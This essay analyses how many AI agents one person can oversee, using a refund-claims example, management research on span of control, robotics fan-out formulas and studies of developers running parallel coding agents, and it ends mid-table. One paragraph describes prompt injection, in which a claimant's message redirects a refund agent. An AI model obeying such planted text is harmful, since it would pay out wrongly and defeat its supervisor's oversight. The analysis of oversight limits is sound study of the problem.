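# Span of control and formalization when one person oversees many AI agents

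## What changes when one person oversees many agents

An AI agent is a model that plans and acts with tools, over many steps, toward an assigned goal. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, with one person, the supervisor, answerable for what the whole group does. Managers of people have always been responsible for more work than they could review. A supervisor of agents can review a much smaller share, and some of the usual coping methods work differently or stop working.

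Suppose one person oversees a retailer's forty AI agents, which each settle 15 refund claims a day, 600 in total. A full review of one claim takes 6 minutes, in which the supervisor reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks how the agent reached its decision. The supervisor has 360 minutes a day for oversight, but reviewing every claim would take 3,600. The supervisor can therefore review 60 claims a day, one in ten, and the agents settle the other 540 without anyone seeing them.

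If the supervisor read all 600 claims in the time available, each would get 36 seconds, enough to see the amount and not much else. Nine more supervisors could cover every claim. But if settling a claim by hand takes about as long as reviewing one, those ten people could do the job without agents, so the retailer saves labour only because most claims go unread.

### Terms from the study of organizations

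Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor directly oversees. The idea came into management theory from the army. The British general Ian Hamilton argued in 1921 that one person could effectively handle three to six others, and writers on business administration adopted this view, though later research on managers found much more variation. In the refund example the span is forty. A supervisor who read every claim could oversee only four agents, because reading their claims would fill the 360 minutes. Span also matters to managers because, as Clark (2026) points out in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, their pay has long depended on the size of their workforce. Clark asks what happens when that workforce consists of agents.

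Formalization is the degree to which written rules, procedures and records, set in advance, govern the work. The sociologist Max Weber treated written rules and files as a mark of bureaucracy. In the 1960s the Aston Group, a research team in Birmingham, measured formalization by recording which documents an organization had, such as manuals and job descriptions.

Formalization tends to displace judgment, which means deciding a case on its particulars, including those no rule mentions. Say the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer writes on day 33 because she has been in hospital. Under the rule she gets no refund, though a person reading her message might well grant one.

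Management by exception means letting routine work proceed unseen and giving the supervisor only the cases that meet set criteria. The engineer Frederick Taylor set out the principle for factory managers in 1903. An escalation occurs when an agent or a monitor passes such a case to the supervisor. Escalations take time from the supervisor's other reviews. If the criteria pick out 40 claims a day, they take 240 minutes, and the supervisor has time for only 20 of the remaining 560.

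In an audit, someone checks a selected part of finished work to learn about the whole. The practice comes from accounting, where auditors once tried to check every entry in a company's books but turned to samples as companies grew too large for that.

### Why a wider span pushes toward rules and records

With four refund agents, the supervisor needs hardly any written policy, because they can read every claim and decide the hospital case when it turns up. With eight agents, half the claims go unread, and with forty, nine in ten do. The supervisor then needs another way to settle the unread claims.

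Rules can save the supervisor time. Judging each claim takes 6 minutes. A rule about late returns might take an hour to write, but it then applies to every late return the retailer ever gets, without taking any more of the supervisor's time. A wider span makes rules look more attractive because each one covers more cases. But the supervisor has to decide how to handle those cases before seeing them.

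A supervisor who has not read a claim knows only what is in its record, and reading 540 free-text explanations is no more practical than reading 540 claims. So each record needs fixed fields for the amount, the reason for return, the rule applied, and the evidence seen. With those fields, the supervisor can learn in a minute that payments for goods "damaged in transit" doubled on Tuesday. But a detail with no field, like the hospital stay, will not show up in the count.

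A wide span of control does not always lead to many written rules. The head of a hospital department can oversee many doctors with few written rules about diagnosis, because the doctors learned much of what those rules would cover during years of training. A retailer could likewise rely on a model's training and let the agents judge for themselves. That may be reasonable, and more so as models improve. But the department head also relies on licensing and on doctors being accountable for their own mistakes. The refund supervisor has neither, and so needs records and audits to check whether the agents' judgment is good.

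Foster (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, arguing that the old model of interaction, in which a person issues a command and a machine executes it, fails once many agents run continuously. One person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds, so the supervisor's task becomes deciding which agents to look at and when to step in.

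The research institute Data & Society (2026) studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory and distinguished three practices. Steering sets the agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. Real-time monitoring helps people notice serious failures during the work. Post-hoc auditing reconstructs what happened. The institute considers all three necessary but limited. A wide span probably hurts monitoring most, because one person cannot watch forty agents at once, whereas one set of instructions can steer all of them and audits can be done later.

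### How agents differ from employees

A conventional refund program would raise fewer of these problems because engineers can read and test its rules before it runs. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An agent works out its course of action as it goes, based on its goal, observations, memory and available tools. Because that course of action does not exist beforehand, people cannot inspect it and can only test the system that will produce it. In this respect an agent is more like a clerk than a program, though the similarity is limited.

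Agents work faster than people read. An agent might well settle its 15 claims before the supervisor has finished reviewing two. Foster notes that a continuously running agent acts between human observations, so by the time someone notices a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past, and no one may have been watching when the agent made them. Data & Society adds that agents can act across many systems at once, which lets a small mistake spread. A human clerk who misunderstands the returns policy takes all day to settle 15 claims, so a colleague may correct the misunderstanding before the clerk has finished them.

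Agents also run as copies. If all forty use the same model and instructions, they can have a shared fault, an error that many agents make in the same way. Suppose one claim in twenty concerns an opened box, and the policy on opened boxes is easy to misread. One human clerk who misreads it will get fewer than one claim a day wrong, while forty agents that misread it will get 30 wrong, all in the same direction. Because the agents are alike, a claim handled by any one of them is also evidence about all of them, and one correction can fix them all. This is only a tendency, since a model's output can vary from run to run, and agents that keep a memory of past work may diverge as their experiences differ.

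A supervisor can stop all forty agents, change a line in their instructions and restart them within minutes, much faster than anyone could retrain an office of forty people. The supervisor can also test a proposed rule before it affects customers, by rerunning the 3,000 claims from the last five days with payments switched off and counting how many decisions change. Human clerks would have to be paid for another week to repeat the work, and their memory of the claims could influence their decisions.

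This has limits. Stopping the agents does not recover money they have already paid out. A second run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the new rule. Foster points out that shutting down a long-running agent, even when it is technically easy, can throw away useful context the agent has built up.

Organizations rely heavily on pay and dismissal, but neither affects how agents behave. Auditing people deters carelessness as well as detecting it, because a clerk who knows that one claim in ten will be checked has a reason to take care with all ten. When auditing agents, the supervisor should count only on detecting carelessness. To change what the agents do, the supervisor has to change their instructions, their permissions or the model itself. The care agents take when nobody is checking comes from their training and instructions, and in most companies another firm did the training.

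The last difference is who can give an agent orders. A clerk can tell a customer's letter from a memo by the boss, but an agent interprets both in the same way, as Foster explains, and there is no structural barrier between what it reads and what it should obey. A claimant can exploit this by writing a message that redirects the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. People can be tricked too, but a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, while a message that works on one refund agent has a good chance of working on the other thirty-nine.

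### The scale of agent use in 2026

The load on supervisors is clearest in software, and many of the published figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, with AI writing all of his code. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague would traditionally read before it is added. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day reading 27 of them would have under 18 minutes for each.

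By June, according to Fortune (2026), Cherny was saying that another instance of Claude, rather than a person, gives the instructions in most Claude Code sessions. The same article describes a developer, Jared Sumner, who used Claude to rewrite Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language in six days. Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. Even if that estimate is too high, one person could not read that much code in six days.

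The company-wide figures also changed quickly. The Decoder, citing a June account from Anthropic, reported that Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reported that Claude now writes 90% of the code.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and they are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in 2025 about an earlier version of the claim, warned that the share depends heavily on what one counts, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a productivity gain. For oversight, the volume of code matters more than the share, and the volume is now plainly more than anyone can read.

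In a June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. That division may be changing. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes that AI companies publish a measure of how well they oversee their agents' actions.

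### The human-agent ratio

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) named the staffing side of this problem the human-agent ratio, which covers how many agents a role or task needs and how many people are needed to guide them. Both people and agents are underused when there are too few agents per person. With too many, people can no longer apply judgment to what the agents do, the business takes on risk, and staff burn out. Microsoft expects the right ratio to vary by task, process and industry.

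That seems right, but the number of agents is an odd measure of the supervisor's workload. The retailer could replace its forty agents with ten that settle 60 claims each, or with one that settles all 600, and the supervisor would still face 3,600 minutes of reading. The workload depends on the number of decisions, how long each takes to check, and how many are worth checking. The number of agents matters in its own right mainly when each has a different job, since a person supervising forty separate software projects has to keep track of all forty.

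So changing the number of agents will not solve the refund supervisor's problem, which is being answerable for 540 decisions a day that no person has read. Rules can settle many of those claims in advance, and audits can show roughly how the rest are going. But they would have caught the case of the customer in hospital only if someone had anticipated it when writing the rules or an audit had happened to sample her claim. How much of the supervisor's judgment do rules and audits have to replace, and what is lost when they do?

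## What research on human managers found about span

In the first half of the twentieth century, management writers tried to work out how many people one manager could handle, and many settled on about five. Researchers later counted fifty or more people under some factory supervisors. Later studies don't give an ideal number, but they suggest which kinds of work make a wide span hard to manage, and most of these findings also apply to AI agents.

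### The search for an ideal number

Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, turned Hamilton's rule of thumb for armies into a principle for businesses. He set the limit at five, or at most six, subordinates whose work interlocks. He took his theoretical argument from a 1933 paper by the consultant V. A. Graicunas, which he, Gulick and colleagues reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937).

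Graicunas thought managers underestimated their load because they counted only their dealings with each subordinate separately. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He has a relationship with each of them. He also deals with them together, which Graicunas counted as two more relationships because each behaves differently when the other is there. Graicunas also counted what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, since Tom has to bear both in mind when he gives them joint work. Two subordinates therefore give Tom six relationships to keep track of.

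A manager with n subordinates has n direct relationships with them, and the subordinates have n(n − 1) cross relationships among themselves. Each subordinate can also belong to 2^(n−1) − 1 groups with at least one colleague, which makes n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
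| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Going from four subordinates to five adds 56 relationships, an increase of 127 percent, but Graicunas reckoned it adds only 20 percent to working capacity. He concluded that managers should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

By the same formula, the supervisor of forty refund agents has about 22 trillion relationships to manage. That number can't usefully describe the job, because the formula counts every relationship that could exist, whether or not it takes up any of the manager's time. Most of the possible groups among twelve people never meet, and a subordinate who needs an hour of help every day counts the same as one who needs none. Graicunas admitted that he had no way to weight the different kinds of relationship, and he chose the most inclusive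 count as the safest.

He then assumed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are the formula's figures for four subordinates, so his limit comes from that assumption, not the formula. He also gave a lower count that includes each pair and group only once. By that count, five subordinates produce 41 relationships, fewer than the 44 that four produce by the higher count.

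Graicunas was more convincing when he exempted routine work, on the grounds that cross and group relationships matter much less when subordinates have little to do with one another. A British infantry general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) makes a similar exception for the lowest level of supervision, where workers repeat one operation and managers can check each person's output figures. Urwick used the exception against critics who pointed to efficient organizations with wide spans. That made his principle hard to refute, since he could say of any successful wide span that the work did not interlock. The exception is still sensible, and it covers the forty refund agents, which settle their claims separately.

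Narrow spans also require more managers. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, calculate that an organization with 600 production workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers if each oversees four people, but 150 in four layers if each oversees five. With a span of forty, it would need 16. Extra layers slow decisions, and the political scientist Herbert Simon objected that narrow spans would produce red tape. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he attacked four accepted principles of administration, including the limited span, as ambiguous and contradictory.

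Neither supporters nor critics of the span-of-control principle had much evidence. Meier and Bohte write that empirical studies of span were "essentially nonexistent" when Simon attacked the principle, and that most later work only described the spans organizations had. David Van Fleet and Arthur Bedeian published a history of the idea in 1977, but Zoller and Muldoon note in *Journey of a concept* (2020) that research has declined since the 1970s. In *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (2011), Nickols still calls the right number "a judgment call."

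### Whether wide spans do harm

Studies of span are hard to compare because researchers measure it differently. In *Defining the Span of Control*, Ouchi and Dowling (1974) showed that the definition used affects both the average span and its correlation with other features of an organization's structure. They thought the concept was useful for measuring how closely a superior stays in contact with subordinates. A headcount can be a misleading measure of that contact, because a manager who has eight subordinates but spends the day in meetings may see less of them than one who works alongside fifteen.

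Contact of this kind seems to explain what Gittell (2001) found in *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*. According to *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*, a later presentation of the research, the study covered flight departures at nine sites over 12 months at Southwest, American, Continental and United. To get a plane away on time, pilots, gate agents, baggage handlers, fuelers and several other groups have to work around one another. *Engaging Co-Workers in Relational Leadership* reports that more supervisors per worker went with better quality, faster turnarounds and higher productivity. Gittell had expected the reverse, that groups that cooperated well would need fewer supervisors.

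Supervisors at American Airlines each oversaw an average of 33.8 airport workers, compared with 8.7 at Southwest. American had been cutting supervisors to make the company leaner. Southwest's supervisors loaded baggage with their crews and, after a delay, tried to find out what had caused it. American's supervisors had little time for this and mostly measured performance, which after a delay meant finding a group to blame. Gittell attributes the better results at narrow spans to coaching and feedback. But that explanation comes from the qualitative part of the research, and with nine sites in four companies, it is hard to separate the effect of span from the other differences between Southwest and American.

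Results from manufacturing are mostly similar. El-Khalil and El-Kassar (2016) found that as spans widened in Chrysler, Ford and General Motors car plants, first-time quality fell and lost output and injuries rose. In the chassis departments, however, span had no significant effect on injuries.

Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr (2001), in *Empowerment, span of control, and safety performance in work teams*, compared 24 workgroups (531 employees) at a large US chemical company that had recently reorganized. Groups with wider spans reported more unsafe behavior and had more accidents. Groups that trained raters judged to be more empowered, meaning they had more control over their own work, did better on both measures. When the researchers analyzed the two factors together, only empowerment predicted safety independently of the other. Wide spans may not have reduced safety in themselves, or 24 groups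 may be too few to separate the effects of two factors that tend to go together.

The largest study by far comes from surgery, where one anesthesiologist may cover several operations at once. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) analysed 578,815 patients who had major operations at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering on average. They matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital.

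Of the patients whose anesthesiologist covered one to two operations, 5.06% died within 30 days or had a major complication. The rate was 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four, which is about seven more patients per thousand than for one to two. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that the result still needs replication.

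Meier and Bohte found the opposite in schools. They studied 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997, which had an average of 13.8 teachers per administrator. Districts with more teachers per administrator had slightly better test scores, after controlling for teachers' pay and experience, class size, spending, and pupils' ethnicity and poverty. Ten more teachers per administrator were associated with only about one more point on the average score.

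The airline, chemical, surgery and school studies all compare spans that organizations had chosen for themselves, so something other than span may explain the results. Organizations often give difficult work narrower spans. In Texas, districts with more teacher turnover had fewer teachers per administrator, and the comparison of test scores did not adjust for turnover. Wide spans might look good there because districts with stable staff need fewer administrators. The bias can also make wide spans look bad, if a company in trouble cuts its supervisors and then performs badly because of the trouble. Burns and colleagues did the most to address these biases, but matching can only account for what hospital records contain.

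Even so, the contrast between schools and airports is plausible. A trained teacher spends most of the day alone with a class and can usually fix a bad lesson the next day, while a departing flight needs a dozen groups to finish at the same moment.

### Whether wide spans go with formal rules

The sociologist Joan Woodward found that spans in British industry varied with the kind of production. She distinguished firms that made products to order, such as shipbuilders, from assembly-line mass producers and from continuous-process plants, such as chemical works. According to Meier and Bohte, first-line supervisors in mass production had an average of 50 workers, and some had 90. Chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates, a number Urwick considered acceptable.

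First-line spans were narrower in the other two kinds of production, and other researchers have found the same curve many times. In *Technology and Span of Control*, Collins and Hull (1986) examined the curve in 95 New Jersey manufacturing firms, starting from the proposition that it reflects how much tasks vary. Tasks on an assembly line vary very little, so one set of instructions can cover most of what a worker will encounter in a day.

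Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, fitted this into a more general account. A manager can coordinate work by giving orders, workers can coordinate by talking to each other, or the organization can standardize how people do the work, the results it expects, or the skills they bring. Mintzberg concluded from the research that the more an organization standardizes, the larger its units can be, because workers need less direct supervision. Units stay small where workers coordinate by talking to each other.

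Written rules are only one kind of standardization. Mintzberg's "machine bureaucracy" has very large operating units and many rules, while his "professional bureaucracy", such as a hospital department, also has large units but few rules. So a wide span usually needs a substitute for direct supervision, though not necessarily written rules.

Wide spans and extensive written rules could occur together because both are more common in large organizations, even if neither leads to the other. Mintzberg cites the Aston researchers, Derek Pugh and colleagues, for the finding that larger organizations formalize more, and Peter Blau and Richard Schoenherr for the finding that larger organizations also have larger units. Outside control also increases formalization. A company that answers to a regulator or parent company may write procedures for reasons unrelated to how many people each manager oversees.

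When rules and span affect each other, either the rules or the wide span may come first. Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* tells an invented story about a pottery studio. A few potters can coordinate by talking, but once there are seven, accidents and mix-ups lead the owner to appoint a manager. Later an analyst splits the work into assembly lines and writes standard instructions for each person. With these instructions, potters need to ask the manager less often, so the manager can oversee more of them.

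American Airlines instead cut the number of supervisors first, and those who remained relied on performance measures because they had little time for anything else. The measures recorded that a flight had left late and which group was officially responsible, but they didn't show anyone how to prevent the next delay, so workers needed as much help as before.

A researcher who surveys companies at a single moment will find wide spans and formal controls in both cases. The researcher can tell the cases apart only by checking whether the rules leave the supervisor with fewer decisions. A clear rule on late returns reduces those decisions if the agents apply it correctly, and the retailer can then reasonably add agents.

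Suppose instead that the retailer starts forty agents and then tells them to enter a reason code for every claim. The supervisor now has a tidier record of the 540 unread claims, but nobody has checked any more of the decisions. The record may well be worth having, but it isn't a reason to think that one person can manage forty agents.

### What carries over to agents

The case for narrow spans at airports rests largely on coaching and on good relations between supervisors and workers, and most of that doesn't apply to agents. A supervisor doesn't need to build a relationship with agents by working beside them, and coaching them only means correcting their shared instructions. The figure of 8.7 workers per supervisor at Southwest is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a person can oversee. But Southwest's supervisors were also there to see why flights left late. A supervisor of agents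 still needs to know why claims go wrong, and one who reads only summary figures is in much the same position as the supervisors at American.

Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 papers with Urwick, thought the right span depended mainly on how varied the work was, how stable the organization was, and how widely its buildings were spread. Meier and Bohte tested his ideas on the Texas districts and found that the number of school sites had no statistically clear effect on how many teachers each administrator had. Distance should matter even less for software.

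Variety in staff jobs mattered a great deal. School districts with more kinds of job had fewer teachers per administrator. The same probably applies to agents, so ten agents that each do a different job may well be harder to oversee than forty that all process refunds.

One exception in Texas was that districts with a wider range of teaching programs, such as bilingual and vocational education, had more teachers per administrator. Meier and Bohte's explanation is that specialized teachers know their own program well, so they can handle its peculiarities and need less supervision. Specialized agents might also need less supervision, provided the supervisor has good evidence that they know their specialty.

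High teacher turnover went with narrower spans, presumably because new teachers need closer supervision. Updating the model that the agents run on is rather like replacing the whole staff at once, because all forty may start to behave differently on the same day. The supervisor would then want to read more claims per agent for a while. With 360 minutes a day, that means running fewer agents or accepting more risk.

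The cross relationships that worried Graicunas are absent when each refund agent settles its own claims, but they appear if the retailer has one agent check the evidence, another decide the claim and a third make the payment. Ten agents that depend on one another in this way could need more of the supervisor's time than forty that work independently. If the first agent misreads a delivery record, the second will probably decide the claim on that basis, and the supervisor may have to check all three agents' work to find the mistake.

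The acceptable span also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the anesthesia study, bad outcomes rose by 0.69 percentage points between the one-to-two and three-to-four groups, which is serious when a bad outcome means death or a major complication. Among 600 refund claims a day, the same rise would mean about four more wrong decisions. A retailer might accept that to avoid paying for a second supervisor, but a health insurer whose agents decide whether patients can have an operation should not.

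## Calculating how many agents one person can supervise

Dividing the attention a supervisor has by the attention each agent needs gives a rough limit on span. Robotics researchers made this calculation in the early 2000s for people operating several robots at once, and an economist made it for firms whose workers refer hard problems to a manager. Both versions work for the refund agents, but the answers depend heavily on quantities that the retailer can learn only by running the agents.

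### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction effort is the effort the operator must then make to get it going again, which they mostly treat as time.

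Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. It takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, a fifth of one person's attention, so one person can serve five such agents. The general formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

which here gives 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the first agent works alone for 20 minutes, the supervisor has time to help four others, and the 1 in the formula is the first agent.

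Making agents more independent doesn't always let one person supervise more of them. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Likewise, an agent with a ten-page brief may work all afternoon, but someone has to spend time writing the brief. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but that doesn't help if the operator wants the job done quickly.

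Interaction effort has four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into instructions. Olsen and Goodrich think the second part, regaining context after a switch, probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Regaining context also gets harder as the number of robots grows, so adding one increases the interaction time for all of them. This makes the simple formula optimistic for large groups.

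### Waiting and switching

In the example, suppose the supervisor needs 3 minutes to work out what an agent has been doing before starting the 5 minutes of useful help. Interaction time is then 8 minutes, and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5.

Agents also lose time waiting for the supervisor. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe a correction that Cummings had developed with a colleague:

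fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, during the interaction itself, or because the operator has lost track of it and doesn't know it needs help. If each agent in the example waits 2 minutes on average, fan-out is 20/(8 + 2) + 1 = 3, down from five before switching and waiting were counted.

The correction counts a minute of an agent's waiting as a minute of the supervisor's time. That is reasonable for a drone that burns fuel while it circles, but a refund claim can usually sit in a queue for an hour without much harm. Lost awareness is more serious for the retailer, because an agent that misreads the policy on opened boxes keeps making wrong decisions until somebody notices.

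Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas on 12 people, who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze. In each eight-minute session, the robots had to find objects and carry them out. Each time a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, as a stand-in for interpreting a camera image. Participants scored a point for each object collected and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. They collected more objects with larger teams, but the number levelled off at six robots, and they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

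None of the formulas consistently predicted this. The version without waiting gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from sessions with more robots. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal. The version with waiting gave similar answers whichever session the measurements came from, but they were too low. Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

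This matters to any company that tries out a few agents before buying more. If the retailer starts with four agents and records how often the supervisor steps in, it may underestimate how long the agents could have worked alone. With forty agents it would probably measure longer neglect times, but the formula would give the same fan-out whether the supervisor left the agents alone because they were doing well or because there was no time to look.

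### Problems that agents refer upward

Robots in these studies come back for new orders again and again. A refund agent finishes most claims by itself and passes on a few, which is closer to how a firm works in the economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In Garicano's model, workers learn to solve common problems and refer the rest to a manager who knows more. Say each worker meets one problem per period and refers a share p of them, and the manager spends a fraction h of the period on each referred problem. Then

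span = 1/(h × p)

If workers refer a fifth of their problems and each referred problem takes a tenth of the manager's period, one manager can support 50 workers. The firm can widen the span by teaching workers more, which lowers p, or by making it quicker to explain a problem to the manager, which lowers h. Teaching costs money, though, so it isn't worth teaching every worker to handle rare problems.

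Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to a hierarchy of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They conclude that the effect depends on how much the AI knows. Basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and pushes people toward solving the exceptions, and firms become smaller and less productive. The formula partly explains this, since workers who know less refer more problems and each manager can support fewer of them. Advanced autonomous AI moves people into routine work, and firms become larger and more productive. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, but autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while advisory AI benefits the least knowledgeable.

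The retailer has agents handle routine claims and a person handle the exceptions, which is the arrangement Ide and Talamàs associate with basic AI. If the agents could resolve harder refund claims than the supervisor, referring those claims upward for an answer would make little sense. But the supervisor might still be accountable for the agents' decisions. Ide and Talamàs's model has no such role, because its managers help with problems and don't check finished work.

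In the model, nobody needs to check the workers' decisions because workers always know when a problem is beyond them, but real agents don't always know this. If all forty misread the opened-box policy, they will settle those 30 claims a day and refer none of them. The escalation rate will be low, and the formula will give a higher number of agents that the supervisor can oversee. A low escalation rate justifies adding agents only if there is separate evidence that the agents escalate the right claims.

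### Four, eighty or forty refund agents

If the supervisor gives every claim a 6-minute review, they can supervise only four agents. If the agents instead escalate 5% of their claims and the supervisor reviews only those, each agent escalates an average of 0.75 claims a day. Reviewing them takes 4.5 minutes, so the supervisor can oversee 360/4.5 = 80 agents. Garicano's formula gives the same result. The supervisor has 360/15 = 24 minutes for every claim an agent handles, so one review takes a quarter of that time and the span is 1/(0.25 × 0.05) = 80. If the agents refer every claim (p = 1), the span is four again.

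With 80 agents, nobody reviews the 1,140 claims a day that the agents don't escalate. If the supervisor reserves half the day for audits, the span drops to 40 agents. Those agents handle 600 claims a day and escalate 30. The supervisor audits another 30, and nobody reviews the remaining 540.

The number forty therefore depends on a review time and an escalation rate that could easily be different. The table shows how many agents one person can supervise while spending 180 minutes a day on escalated claims and 180 on audits.

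| Minutes per escalated claim | 2% escalated | 5% escalated | 10% escalated | 20% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Halving either the escalation rate or the time per escalated claim doubles the span, but the two are probably linked. Escalated claims are likely to be harder than average, so 12 minutes may be more realistic than 6, and that alone would cut the span to 20. As the agents improve or the rules cover more cases, the agents should escalate fewer claims, but those will tend to be the most difficult. If the rate falls from 10% to 5% while the time per claim doubles, the supervisor can't take on any more agents.

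The low escalation rates in the left-hand column let one person supervise many agents. A driverless-taxi company such as Waymo relies on the same arithmetic when its remote staff help only the cars that request it. But a low escalation rate doesn't let the supervisor audit more claims. At 2% and 6 minutes, a hundred agents settle 1,500 claims a day, and the supervisor has time to audit only 30 of them.

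With a span of 80, escalations would also fill every minute of the supervisor's day. Claims don't arrive evenly, so some would have to wait, and a supervisor with no slack would never reliably catch up. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), a study for NASA, modelled a remote pilot making radio calls to air traffic control for four to twelve air taxis, using call times from an experiment with human pilots. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited 5.8 seconds on average. Tripling the number of aircraft to twelve kept the pilot busy 80% of the time and raised the average wait nearly tenfold, to 56 seconds.

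In their model, the average wait equals the time one task takes multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the person is busy. For a 6-minute review, that means:

- 6 minutes of waiting at 50% busy
- 14 minutes at 70%
- 54 minutes at 90%

Saephan and Sadler assumed that the pilot needs no time to switch between calls, which they admit is unrealistic, so real waits would be longer.

With forty agents the queue is manageable, because escalations take up half the supervisor's time and audits can wait. If the supervisor handles escalations first, an escalated claim should wait about 6 minutes plus the time left on any audit in progress.

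That schedule still fills all 360 minutes. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier studies in which operators of several aircraft performed worse when they were busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. They aren't sure that this range applies to the operations they modelled, and it is even less certain to apply to refunds. If it does, and other duties fill the rest of the supervisor's day, the limit is 70% of 360 minutes, or 252 minutes. That would be enough to supervise 56 agents with no audits, or 28 with half the time spent on audits.

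Saephan and Sadler also mention a NASA working group's suggestion that a remote pilot's workload depends on how many exceptions need a person, not on the number of aircraft. The table is consistent with this, since a supervisor with 360 minutes can oversee five agents or two hundred.

### What developers manage in practice

Software developers who run several agents at once usually run about three. For *ParallelPilot*, a Microsoft Research study published in September, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced programmers from their own research organization, half of them PhD interns. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. The most anyone had run on their own machine was eight, although one person had assigned small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions.

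By the fan-out formula, three sessions means that an agent works alone for about twice as long as it then needs attention. Supervising a coding session is much more demanding than supervising a refund agent, because the developer has to keep each session's separate task and history in mind.

Most of the developers had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for a single agent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues described the same trend in robotics in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), where people used the free time that autonomy gave them to manage more robots. All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One developer returned to a window and couldn't remember what the agent in it was supposed to be doing.

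Long and colleagues grouped the developers' ways of coping into five practices called PILOT (planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging). Planning meant breaking a large goal into smaller tasks before starting any agents, and writing down the relevant files, the constraints and the criteria for success. Isolating meant keeping agents out of each other's work, usually by giving them different files. Overlapping tasks create the same problem as Graicunas's cross relationships, and one developer who allowed them spent more time reconciling the changes than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

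The other three practices reduce the time lost to switching and waiting. Seven developers kept logs of what each session had decided and done so that they could resume work quickly. Ten made observing easier by arranging their screens to show every session at a glance. Triaging meant working out which session needed attention next, because it had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken suspiciously long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most often and sometimes found that an agent had been stuck for a while.

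The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to support these practices. It proposes a plan showing which tasks depend on each other, keeps logs automatically, and has a dashboard that flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it in August. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six comparable tasks with an ordinary coding assistant. Half used the tool first.

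| | Ordinary assistant | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
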